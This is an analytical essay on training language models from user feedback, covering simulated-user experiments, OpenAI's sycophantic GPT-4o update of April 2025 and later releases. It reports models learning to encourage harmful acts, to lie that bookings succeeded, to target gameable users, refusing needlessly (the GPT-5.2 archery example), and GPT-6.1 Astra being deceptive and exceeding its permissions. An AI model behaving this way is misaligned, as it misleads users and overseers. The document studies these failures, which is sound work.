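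The method could plausibly protect warranted refusals better than thumbs ratings do. If someone demands help with a weapon and then gets angry, training on the anger should have little effect on a model that would refuse anyway. A follow-up that justifies the request is a bigger problem, because training changes the reply to the original message, which lacked the justification. If a nurse explains why she needs a maximum dose, the model may become more likely to give it to people who have explained nothing. These are inferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 conversations and found mostly small gains on benchmarks of instruction-following, writing, coding and knowledge, none of which test refusals. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to real conversations, also reports gains for users and lists safer reward models as future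 work.

### Training on simulated thumbs ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested training on user ratings, with language models playing the users. This was months before OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers kept the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and used them to update the model with KTO.

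In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rated it well if it supported them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot went from discouraging them to encouraging them and even advising them on how to do it. In another, a booking tool failed and users gave poor ratings when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

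Not all real users would reward bad advice, so the researchers next made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could win their approval by behaving harmfully. The rest rated good advice highly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and give them harmful encouragement, while it advised everyone else properly.

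Among these studies, this experiment comes closest to testing whether a model trained on thumbs-downs would refuse less where it should refuse. In simulation, the chatbot stopped holding back with users who disliked its restraint. But the researchers measured harmful encouragement, not refusals of forbidden requests. It is a fairly safe inference that the result extends to those requests, since most people who make them presumably dislike being turned down. The researchers also did not test whether the ratings would reduce wrongful refusals.

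An average refusal rate would hide much of the damage. If a model dropped its warranted refusals for only 2% of users, its overall refusal rate would fall by at most two percentage points, and a developer hoping to reduce over-refusal could mistake the drop for success. The harmful chatbots also often scored about the same as the original model on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, and any difference disappeared when only 2% of users were gameable.

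Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety training data improved benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario, even when that data made up 75% of the training set. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking scenario, the chatbot trained on filtered data stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them. In the therapy and politics scenarios, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

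A similar filter for refusals would have to discard the thumbs-downs on warranted refusals before training, and the ratings alone cannot pick those out.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and the researchers admit that one scenario was unrealistic. They defend the work with the 2% result, which requires only a few real people to rate harmful answers highly. The behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the 27-billion-parameter version.

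### Thanks for a failed task

A more recent experiment, also with simulated users, shows how politeness can mislead training. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small Qwen3 models work through 30 tasks a day and retrain each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. One judge was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. Its first version read "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with over 90% confidence. The second version also counted attempts as successes when users politely gave up, and on a shopping benchmark, three of the five models trained on its judgments collapsed after the first night.

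The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five models stayed close to those trained on the true outcomes, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work. Kongsilp attributes the decline to too few lessons, since the ones the judge accepted stayed clean. Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, models with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to end up worse (rank correlation −0.81).

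Interpreting users' reactions correctly did not help when users could not see the result. In a customer-service benchmark, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database behind it. The judge interpreted their reactions well, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the model.

Kongsilp did not study refusals, but two kinds of refusal cost look similar. A polite user may thank a chatbot for declining gently and then search elsewhere, and a careless judge would count the refusal as a success. Users who don't notice that an answer was watered down would thank the model sincerely, and training on their thanks would teach it to keep watering down its answers.

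## How OpenAI trained, tested and launched the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, five months after Williams and colleagues published their experiments with simulated users, OpenAI ran into a similar problem with real users. It updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and launched it largely because users in its A/B tests liked it.

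Most of the public record comes from OpenAI, which published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Lambert (2025), who works on training models from human feedback, predicted in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that people would cite the longer post as one of the best summaries of how AI companies decide on releases. He also fills some of the gaps in the post with informed guesses. The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and its account adds to OpenAI's at several points.

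### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company told users that GPT-4o would be better at deciding when to save memories (facts about a user that ChatGPT keeps between conversations), better at solving science and maths problems, and more proactive in conversation. It did not mention that it had changed how it trained on their ratings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. He also admitted that it "glazes too much", slang for flattering excessively, and promised a fix, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

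Over the weekend, users posted examples of the flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes someone who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima, describes another user who asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people who had ever lived. ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, includes more worrying cases. One user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

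Some of these users were baiting the model, so their screenshots show what it could do but not how often it did it. OpenAI's two posts don't give a rate either.

OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, compared the old and new prompts using copies that a well-known jailbreaker had extracted, because OpenAI did not publish them. The old prompt instructed the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one instructed it to be direct and avoid baseless flattery.

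An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, first blamed the old prompt for the flattery. The company later confirmed that the old prompt's line about matching the user's vibe was not the cause, and that the new prompt was a stopgap until the old model was back. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in its weights (the numbers that determine its responses) and new instructions don't remove it.

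OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. The process took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old model back overnight and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Everyone had the older version by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

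The version OpenAI restored was an update from 27 March. OpenAI called its responses "more balanced", but Altman had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates, including the March one, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained available in ChatGPT in some form until February 2026.

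OpenAI's monitoring can catch some faults automatically. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, within a week because its tools had detected a rise in content flags. The company does not describe a similar alert for the April update. Flattery does not break any content rule that a classifier would check, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material.

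### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI makes each update by repeating the later stages of training on an existing base model, which has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad collection of ideal responses written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to prompts, and OpenAI's system scores them to determine which to encourage.

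The score combines several reward signals, which OpenAI says cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and the weights determine how well a correct answer scores when users dislike it.

Engineers test many small adjustments to this process separately, then combine them in a single model. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data, among others, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

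The feedback change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give. In its first post, OpenAI describes these ratings as one of the ways it normally teaches its models to apply its rules, so the new element seems to have been a separate reward signal for them in reinforcement learning. Neither post explains how OpenAI had used the ratings before.

Thumbs ratings are hard to use directly as a reward because reinforcement learning keeps producing new responses that no user has rated. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model, which predicts the rating a user would give. Reward models normally learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Each thumbs rating applies to a single response, so this reward model would have been unusual, though Lambert sees no reason why it couldn't work.

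Lambert also suspects that the reward signal was too easy to exploit. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained against it for long enough finds responses that score well without being better. Lambert argues that when there are several rewards, training always optimizes the simplest one. That is probably not true in every case, but predicting that a user will enjoy praise is certainly simpler than checking whether a business plan makes sense.

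Thumbs ratings have another weakness, which Lambert takes from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Schulman thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as always happens with thumbs ratings. The person who proposed the cereal cafe also rates the response to it, and a stranger would have less reason to prefer the compliment.

OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o* (Franzen, 2025) reports that Joanne Jang, who led the team responsible for the model's behaviour, admitted on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used signals such as the thumbs-up. OpenAI has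 not revealed what the primary signal was or how much weight any signal had.

### How one more signal can change which answer wins

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a signal can lose its influence without anyone removing it. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into the soggy cereal cafe, and the model writes two answers. The candid one explains why the cafe would probably fail, and the flattering one calls the idea bold and original. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The thumbs signal, which predicts the user's rating, scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight of the thumbs signal, then

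total score = (1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × thumbs score

| Weight of the thumbs signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Before the update, the thumbs signal has no weight and the candid answer wins easily. When the thumbs signal has a 30% weight, the flattering answer wins, even though the primary signal favours the candid one and counts for more than twice as much. This happens because the primary signal scores the two answers only 0.2 apart, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.6 apart. A signal with a modest weight can decide the outcome if it scores the answers far apart and the other signals score them nearly the same.

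The flattering answer leads by only 0.04, but reinforcement learning repeats the comparison over many prompts. If flattery has a small lead on most of them, training keeps pushing the model toward it.

The calculation also shows how changes that each pass testing alone can do damage in combination. At a weight of 20%, the thumbs signal leaves the candid answer ahead, so an engineer who tested it alone would see no problem. A second signal that also follows users' tastes, with the same scores and weight, would pass too. With both in place, the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, and the flattering answer scores 0.72 against 0.60 for the candid one. A warranted refusal could lose to a harmful answer in the same way, since refused users have reason to click thumbs-down.

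Some of the changes in the real update involved memory and data, which fit less neatly into a weighted sum. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Lambert points out that this is hard to test because memory differs from user to user, so OpenAI would need made-up users covering the whole range of normal use.

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". It has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal, which would require retraining the update without that signal and comparing the two models. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries were more definite. They said that teams examined what had gone into the update on the Monday of the rollback and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

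OpenAI may have trained on other user preferences besides thumbs ratings. People involved told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices, according to the article in To Vima. In its posts, OpenAI mentions side-by-side preferences only as a way of testing a finished model. If both accounts are right, users' approval influenced training in two ways, and lowering the weight of thumbs ratings would have addressed only one.

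### What the checks before launch showed

**Offline evaluations.** OpenAI runs each candidate model on fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. The April update's results generally looked good, including on the tests of behaviour. None of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, although sycophancy already went against OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the launch process.

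Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries note, and Georgetown Law points to public test sets that OpenAI could have used. Those sets might have caught only part of the problem. One data set behind the research that Georgetown Law cites consists of 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanoes form mountains, and a model fails if it endorses them. Whether a start-up idea is genius has no correct answer in the same sense, and a large part of users' complaints concerned flattery of that kind.

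**Spot checks.** Before each launch, experienced model designers talk to the new model at length. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks", and they are meant to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests miss. Some testers felt that the new model was slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two problems are hard to separate, since gushing over everything is also a problem of tone.

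OpenAI's safety evaluations can block a launch. They mostly check whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm, though OpenAI also tests answers about suicide, health and other high-stakes subjects. It also has internal and external testers attack its most advanced models and risky new products. It had tests for false statements and deception, but used them mainly to track progress, not to block releases. OpenAI gives no separate safety result for the April update, but a candidate reaches A/B testing only after its safety checks, so the update presumably passed.

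A sycophantic model can harm users who have no bad intentions. For example, someone who says they have stopped taking their medication is asking for support, and can be hurt if the model gives it. Tests built around attackers would miss this harm. The health tests might have caught it, but reports of ChatGPT congratulating such users suggest that either those tests did not cover the situation or the model usually passed them.

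In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the candidate model to a small number of users and compared thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many people took part or how long the tests ran. The results "seemed to indicate" that users liked the new model, but OpenAI later acknowledged that the tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

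The thumbs ratings in the A/B test were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had just trained the model to get good ratings. Good results showed that the training had worked, but users would have clicked thumbs-up whether the model had become more useful or just more flattering. Side-by-side choices are a more independent check because users have to compare responses. They still reflect the taste of the person who asked the question, and they would be less independent if OpenAI had also trained on such choices, as the Wall Street Journal's sources claim.

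In its first post, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer test might have helped, since people may enjoy compliments at first and later find them grating. But the public noticed the flattery within two days. People on X and Reddit were looking for it and comparing dozens of answers to other people's questions, while the test users saw one answer at a time, about their own lives, and nobody asked them whether it was too kind.

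### The launch decision

The update scored well on almost everything OpenAI could measure, but some expert testers had misgivings. OpenAI launched it anyway. In its post of 2 May, the company said it had done so because of the positive signals from test users, and called the decision "the wrong call".

Franzen asks why a company would have expert testers if it gives their judgement no more weight than the preferences of a crowd. Lambert is more forgiving. He estimates that a company checks roughly a hundred or more signals before a release, and most of them showed that the update had improved the model. Slightly strange models are also common. Many programmers thought that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was worse than its predecessor, for instance, but its problems were minor. Researchers spend their careers raising measurable scores, so overruling the scores on a hunch feels reckless to them. A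 tester who senses something odd may also doubt their own reaction.

Lambert's defence is better as an explanation of the decision than as a justification for it. A hundred good scores would far outweigh a few uneasy testers if the scores were independent, but many were not, because the ratings, side-by-side choices and usage figures all depended on whether people enjoyed the answers. The fixed tests had no question about flattery. The objections came from the testers, who were the only people to have read the model's answers with OpenAI's rules in mind and without being the person it was flattering.

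OpenAI had previously launched a GPT-4o update mainly because users liked it. It said in its August 2024 release notes that users tended to prefer that update, according to its experiments and their comments. It added that it would like to tell people exactly how the responses differed, but that working out how to measure such changes was still a research problem. The reason for users' preference turned out to matter more with the April 2025 update, but OpenAI again couldn't say precisely what it was at launch.

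OpenAI also expected a "fairly subtle update" and didn't proactively explain it beyond the release notes and posts on X. That expectation may have made the testers' doubts easier to set aside, because a strange tone seems like a minor risk when the change is small.

### What the New York Times investigation adds

OpenAI describes one candidate that went through its checks, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company chose among many versions of GPT-4o, which engineers had made with slightly different training recipes. The company selected a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety, then A/B tested those with groups of users. The winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day, according to four employees.

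OpenAI's posts leave out the most important detail here, whether people came back each day, and refer only to "usage patterns", which could mean almost anything. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues wondered why it mattered whether people used the product at all. An OpenAI spokeswoman defended the measure, telling the reporters that people return because ChatGPT is useful.

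She is right that useful products bring people back, but flattering ones do too, so the return rate doesn't show which kind a developer has built. Unlike thumbs ratings, it does measure behaviour beyond a single conversation, and OpenAI promised in its first post to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. HH appears to have done well on a longer-term measure too, though nobody has disclosed the test period.

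Choosing among enough candidate models by what users like could also produce a sycophantic model, even at a company that never trained on thumbs ratings. Suppose the finalists were all trained on the same signals but, by chance, some flattered users more than others. If flattery raises ratings and return visits, the test will tend to pick the most flattering finalist. Both training and selection may have made HH sycophantic, since OpenAI trained on user approval and then selected for it.

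The two accounts differ most over what the testers noticed. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

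The accounts may be compatible. OpenAI's statement covers only its hands-on testing, and in the same sentence the company acknowledges that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The reporters say the Slack channel existed before the launch but give no date. If the team did discuss sycophancy in HH by name before the launch, though, OpenAI's statement that testers felt something was "slightly off" makes their warning sound vaguer than it was. Some of the employees spoke anonymously, and readers cannot see the channel.

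In March, before the update, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Those people were using versions before HH, so the emails were not evidence against the update, but they did show that some users took the model's agreement very seriously.

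Six months before the investigation, Lambert rejected the idea, held by several well-respected people in AI, that OpenAI had deliberately made the model flattering to keep people hooked. He said he had spoken to people who train models' behaviour at leading companies, and that user retention was not "remotely on their radar". They were more concerned with making models suitably permissive on sensitive topics, which includes not refusing too much. He may be right about the trainers, but Turley's team worked on the product, not on training, and the reporters' account could be true even if nobody wanted the model to flatter users. The trainers could have been trying to make the model more helpful while the company picked the version that brought people back.

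Even so, OpenAI benefited from a model that people wanted to return to. To Vima reports that people inside the company credited GPT-4o with big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025. The version that OpenAI restored was still sycophantic. The badly weighted ingredient in the April update may therefore explain how extreme HH was, but GPT-4o already had the tendency.

OpenAI has not published several facts that would settle these questions. Georgetown Law asks which metrics the company used, what score a model needed for release, how the April update did on each metric, and who approved it. Some of the answers may come out through the courts or regulators. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

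## What OpenAI's postmortem says about weighing user signals

In its postmortem of the April 2025 update, OpenAI explained why ChatGPT had started to flatter people. It never mentioned refusals, so any lesson about refusal cost is an inference from a different problem. The case is still useful because OpenAI described how it weighed users' approval against other evidence when the two conflicted, and a change in how often a model refuses would go through the same process.

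### Which evidence could stop a launch

In April 2025, OpenAI could block a launch over a failed safety evaluation but, at least in practice, not over a tester's unease about the model's personality. OpenAI described its choice as whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when its fixed tests and A/B tests looked good. It released the update because users approved of it. Willison thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the testers.

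OpenAI's safety evaluations concentrated on malicious users, so they would probably have blocked the launch of an update that made ChatGPT more willing to help with weapons. But OpenAI lists no blocking evaluation for an update that made ChatGPT refuse to say which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The company would have had to notice that problem in its tests of general usefulness, its testers' impressions, or users' ratings and behaviour.

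User signals could also have determined whether the model kept some warranted refusals. Safety tests can't cover every request, so the model must sometimes judge for itself whether to hold back, as when someone wants praise for giving up their medication. If users gave higher ratings to a model that held back less, OpenAI might have had no other measurement to weigh against those ratings.

### From flattery to refusals

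Users tend to dislike refusals, much as they dislike criticism, because they hoped for something else. Training that favours compliments over candid advice should therefore also favour answers over refusals, whether or not the refusal was warranted. This fits with Arena voters' dislike of ethical refusals and with the chatbot that learned from simulated users to encourage drug-taking.

The April update may have shown signs of this. According to Georgetown Law, users reported that it had supported plans to commit terrorism. But this claim is unverified and concerns a few conversations, and OpenAI's posts include no comparison of how often the update and its predecessor refused the same requests.

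There are reasons to doubt the inference. OpenAI's training also rewarded safe answers, and its blocking evaluations protected refusals of dangerous requests but not candour. A model can also flatter the user in almost any conversation, but it refuses only a small share of requests, as the public chat logs showed. A reward for good ratings would therefore affect its tone far more often than its refusals. The rarity of refusals protects them less if the developer trains a reward model on the ratings, because that model can learn to score refusals lower and do so on every risky prompt in training.

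OpenAI blames the thumbs signal but still calls it "often useful" and says that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". A developer that ignored ratings could easily miss wrongful refusals of requests that its fixed tests don't include. Developers can also learn from ratings without training on them. For example, they could use thumbs-downs to find refusals, check each one against their rules, and only then decide what to change.

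### What users' complaints changed in GPT-5.3 Instant

In March 2026, OpenAI acknowledged feedback that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it should have been able to answer safely, or sounded preachy. It did so in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the announcement of the next version of ChatGPT's most-used model. OpenAI does not say whether it learned this from thumbs ratings, support tickets or posts on social media.

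In OpenAI's example, a user asked for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant agreed to help with the physics but declined to help with hitting a real target at long range. It offered calculations with fictional numbers instead and asked whether the user wanted them for a game, a story, a physics lesson or real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant asked about the bow, the arrow and the distance, and worked through a simple example. OpenAI says the older model "eventually answers the question" after a lengthy preamble. An archer might call GPT-5.2's reply a partial refusal, since it offered only a "safe version" of the calculation. The reply began with "Yes", so someone skimming the logs could have counted it as an answer.

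The older model's reply looks like the kind OpenAI had begun to encourage the year before. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on that model's safety tests, describes the change. The company had trained earlier models either to help fully or to refuse outright, but now trained them to give as much help as its safety rules allow. OpenAI argues that this suits requests in biology or cybersecurity that are safe to answer in general terms but risky to answer in detail. The archery reply shows how this approach can go wrong when the details are harmless.

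OpenAI claims that GPT-5.3 Instant "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals" but gives no figures. It did give figures for factual errors. On a test built from ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as factually wrong, it reported that the new model made up 22.5% fewer facts with web access and 9.6% fewer without it. OpenAI could test refusals in the same way, by collecting requests whose refusal users had complained about, removing those that were rightly refused, and counting how many of the rest the new model answers. This would show whether a new version had fixed known wrongful refusals, but not how common such refusals are.

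The day before the announcement, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), which reports that the new model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on tests for disallowed sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI does not connect the lower scores with the drop in refusals, and retraining can change many behaviours at once. Still, the scores would also fall if the model had lost some warranted refusals along with the wrongful ones. OpenAI built the tests from difficult conversations, so the scores don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

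OpenAI launched the model anyway. For sexual content, it relied on separate safeguards in ChatGPT. For self-harm, it said it had not observed an increase in undesirable responses in live testing. It promised to investigate why the fixed and live tests gave different results. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave live results more weight than a warning from another source. This time, however, it was counting bad responses, not just measuring whether users were pleased.

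OpenAI's rules may also change. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that GPT-5.3 Instant did not support adult content because the company was still working out "how to maximize user freedom while maintaining our high safety bar". If OpenAI later allows erotica for adults, refusing to write it will go from warranted to wrongful, but users who want erotica will probably rate the refusal equally badly before and after the change.

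### How OpenAI has followed up on its promises

In the postmortem, OpenAI promised to change how it tests and approves updates. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that outsiders could not tell whether it had, because it had published no technical details of its fixes and arranged no independent checks. Most of the evidence on these promises therefore comes from OpenAI itself. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, describes a wider problem. Apart from a few company reports, it is unclear how chatbots behave at the scale of hundreds of millions of users.

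The clearest progress is on sycophancy tests, which the company had promised to add to its launch process. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. It then reported these results:

| Model | Score on fixed test (lower is better) | Sycophancy in live A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version at the time | 0.145 | Baseline |
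| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paid users |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | Not reported |

OpenAI based its live figures on a random sample of responses from early A/B tests. The sample included responses to people who never click a rating button, and the result did not depend on whether users liked the answer. The same kind of sampling would work for wrongful refusals.

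OpenAI did not publish the initial rate of sycophancy. A 69% drop would leave about 3% of GPT-4o's responses sycophantic if the rate started at 10%, or about 0.3% if it started at 1%. The company called the live figures preliminary and gave no margin of error.

It also does not explain whether training and testing used separate scoring systems. If they used the same one, part of the improvement may show only that GPT-5 had learned to score well on it. The April update had the same weakness with thumbs ratings. Georgetown Law also reports experts' warnings that models may learn more skilful sycophancy that is harder to detect.

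OpenAI gave no sycophancy figures in its safety reports on GPT-5.1 in November 2025 or GPT-5.3 Instant, but it did report on related problems. In the postmortem, it had acknowledged that far more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reported a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards for users in distress. By GPT-5.1, its standard pre-launch safety tests covered mental health and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

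### Better A/B tests and their limits

OpenAI had also promised better A/B tests. According to the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the company now measured bad responses on sensitive subjects during A/B tests and compared the results with those from its fixed tests. It later made the same comparison for self-harm with GPT-5.3 Instant.

| Model and problem | Compared with | Fixed tests | Live A/B tests |
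|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, mental health | October version of GPT-5 Instant | Slightly worse | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, emotional reliance | October version of GPT-5 Instant | Slightly worse | Worse, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, emotional reliance | GPT-5 Thinking | Slightly worse | Better, high confidence |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, self-harm | GPT-5.2 Instant | Worse | No increase in bad responses observed |

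Fixed tests and live tests can disagree without either being wrong. OpenAI explains that its fixed tests are close to a worst case, typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. Live tests cover ordinary use and can pick up changes in how people behave.

Live tests are bad at detecting rare problems, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one response in 10,000 handles a crisis badly and that each group in an A/B test receives 100,000 responses. The old model would produce about 10 bad responses, and a new model that was 50% worse would produce about 15. Chance typically moves counts this small by three or four, so the test could easily miss the difference. OpenAI acknowledges that its figures have wide error bars for this reason, and it keeps measuring after launch. The reassuring result on self-harm for GPT-5.3 Instant may therefore mean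 only that the test was too small to detect an increase.

Wrongful refusals are probably easier to count than badly handled crises because they are more common. The hypothetical product that wrongly refuses 5,000 people in a million conversations would wrongly refuse about 500 in a test group of 100,000. A 50% increase would add 250, far more than chance would explain, but detecting it would require reviewers to tell which refusals were wrong.

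### Blocking a launch over behaviour

OpenAI's most important promise was to consider blocking a launch over behavioural problems, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. It committed to doing so based on testers' judgement or indirect measurements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant despite worse results on emotional reliance in both kinds of test. It argued that the model still did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant, and the live result was uncertain. The launch did not break OpenAI's promise, since the company had not committed to stopping every update that did slightly worse on something. But it does show that OpenAI can still release a model despite a behavioural warning.

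The best evidence that a model's behaviour can block its launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

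When OpenAI scrapped the Astra launch, it had measurements to rely on, not just testers' doubts as in April 2025. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Jain told the Journal the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The press accounts include no A/B results, so it is unclear whether the company turned down a model that users liked. OpenAI was also under scrutiny because its agents had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face that summer, and this may have influenced the decision more than its promise from the previous year.

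Astra offers a close parallel to refusals. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before it had finished a task, but could also carry on without asking permission when it should have. Jain described the balance as difficult. A developer that measured only unfinished tasks would have seen an improvement, just as a developer that measured only the refusal rate would see one if a model stopped refusing dangerous requests.

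OpenAI also planned, "in some cases", an opt-in alpha phase in which users would comment on a model before launch. Users can explain in comments what a rating leaves out. An alpha tester might have written that the April update praised everything, and an archer might have explained why fictional numbers were no use. But alpha volunteers probably resemble Arena visitors more than they resemble ordinary users.

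### The argument over return visits

Return visits had helped the April update win its A/B test. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it did not aim to hold people's attention and cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company calls its aim "healthy engagement".

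Critics reply that A/B tests on return visits will gradually favour updates that keep users over updates that help them. An update meant to fix one problem usually changes other behaviours too. If a company releases only the updates that keep return visits up, over many rounds it accumulates whatever changes bring people back. Some will be improvements. Others might lead the model to suggest another question after the user has finished, to guess when it should admit ignorance, or to encourage emotional attachment.

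This pressure is weaker than the pressure from training on ratings, because an A/B test gives one result for a whole update, while reinforcement learning compares many individual responses. A company can also overrule the test. But Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

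OpenAI had some evidence that frequent use is not always a good sign. Its researchers and a team at MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more, so the study doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them, but it does weaken the argument that people who keep returning must be benefiting.

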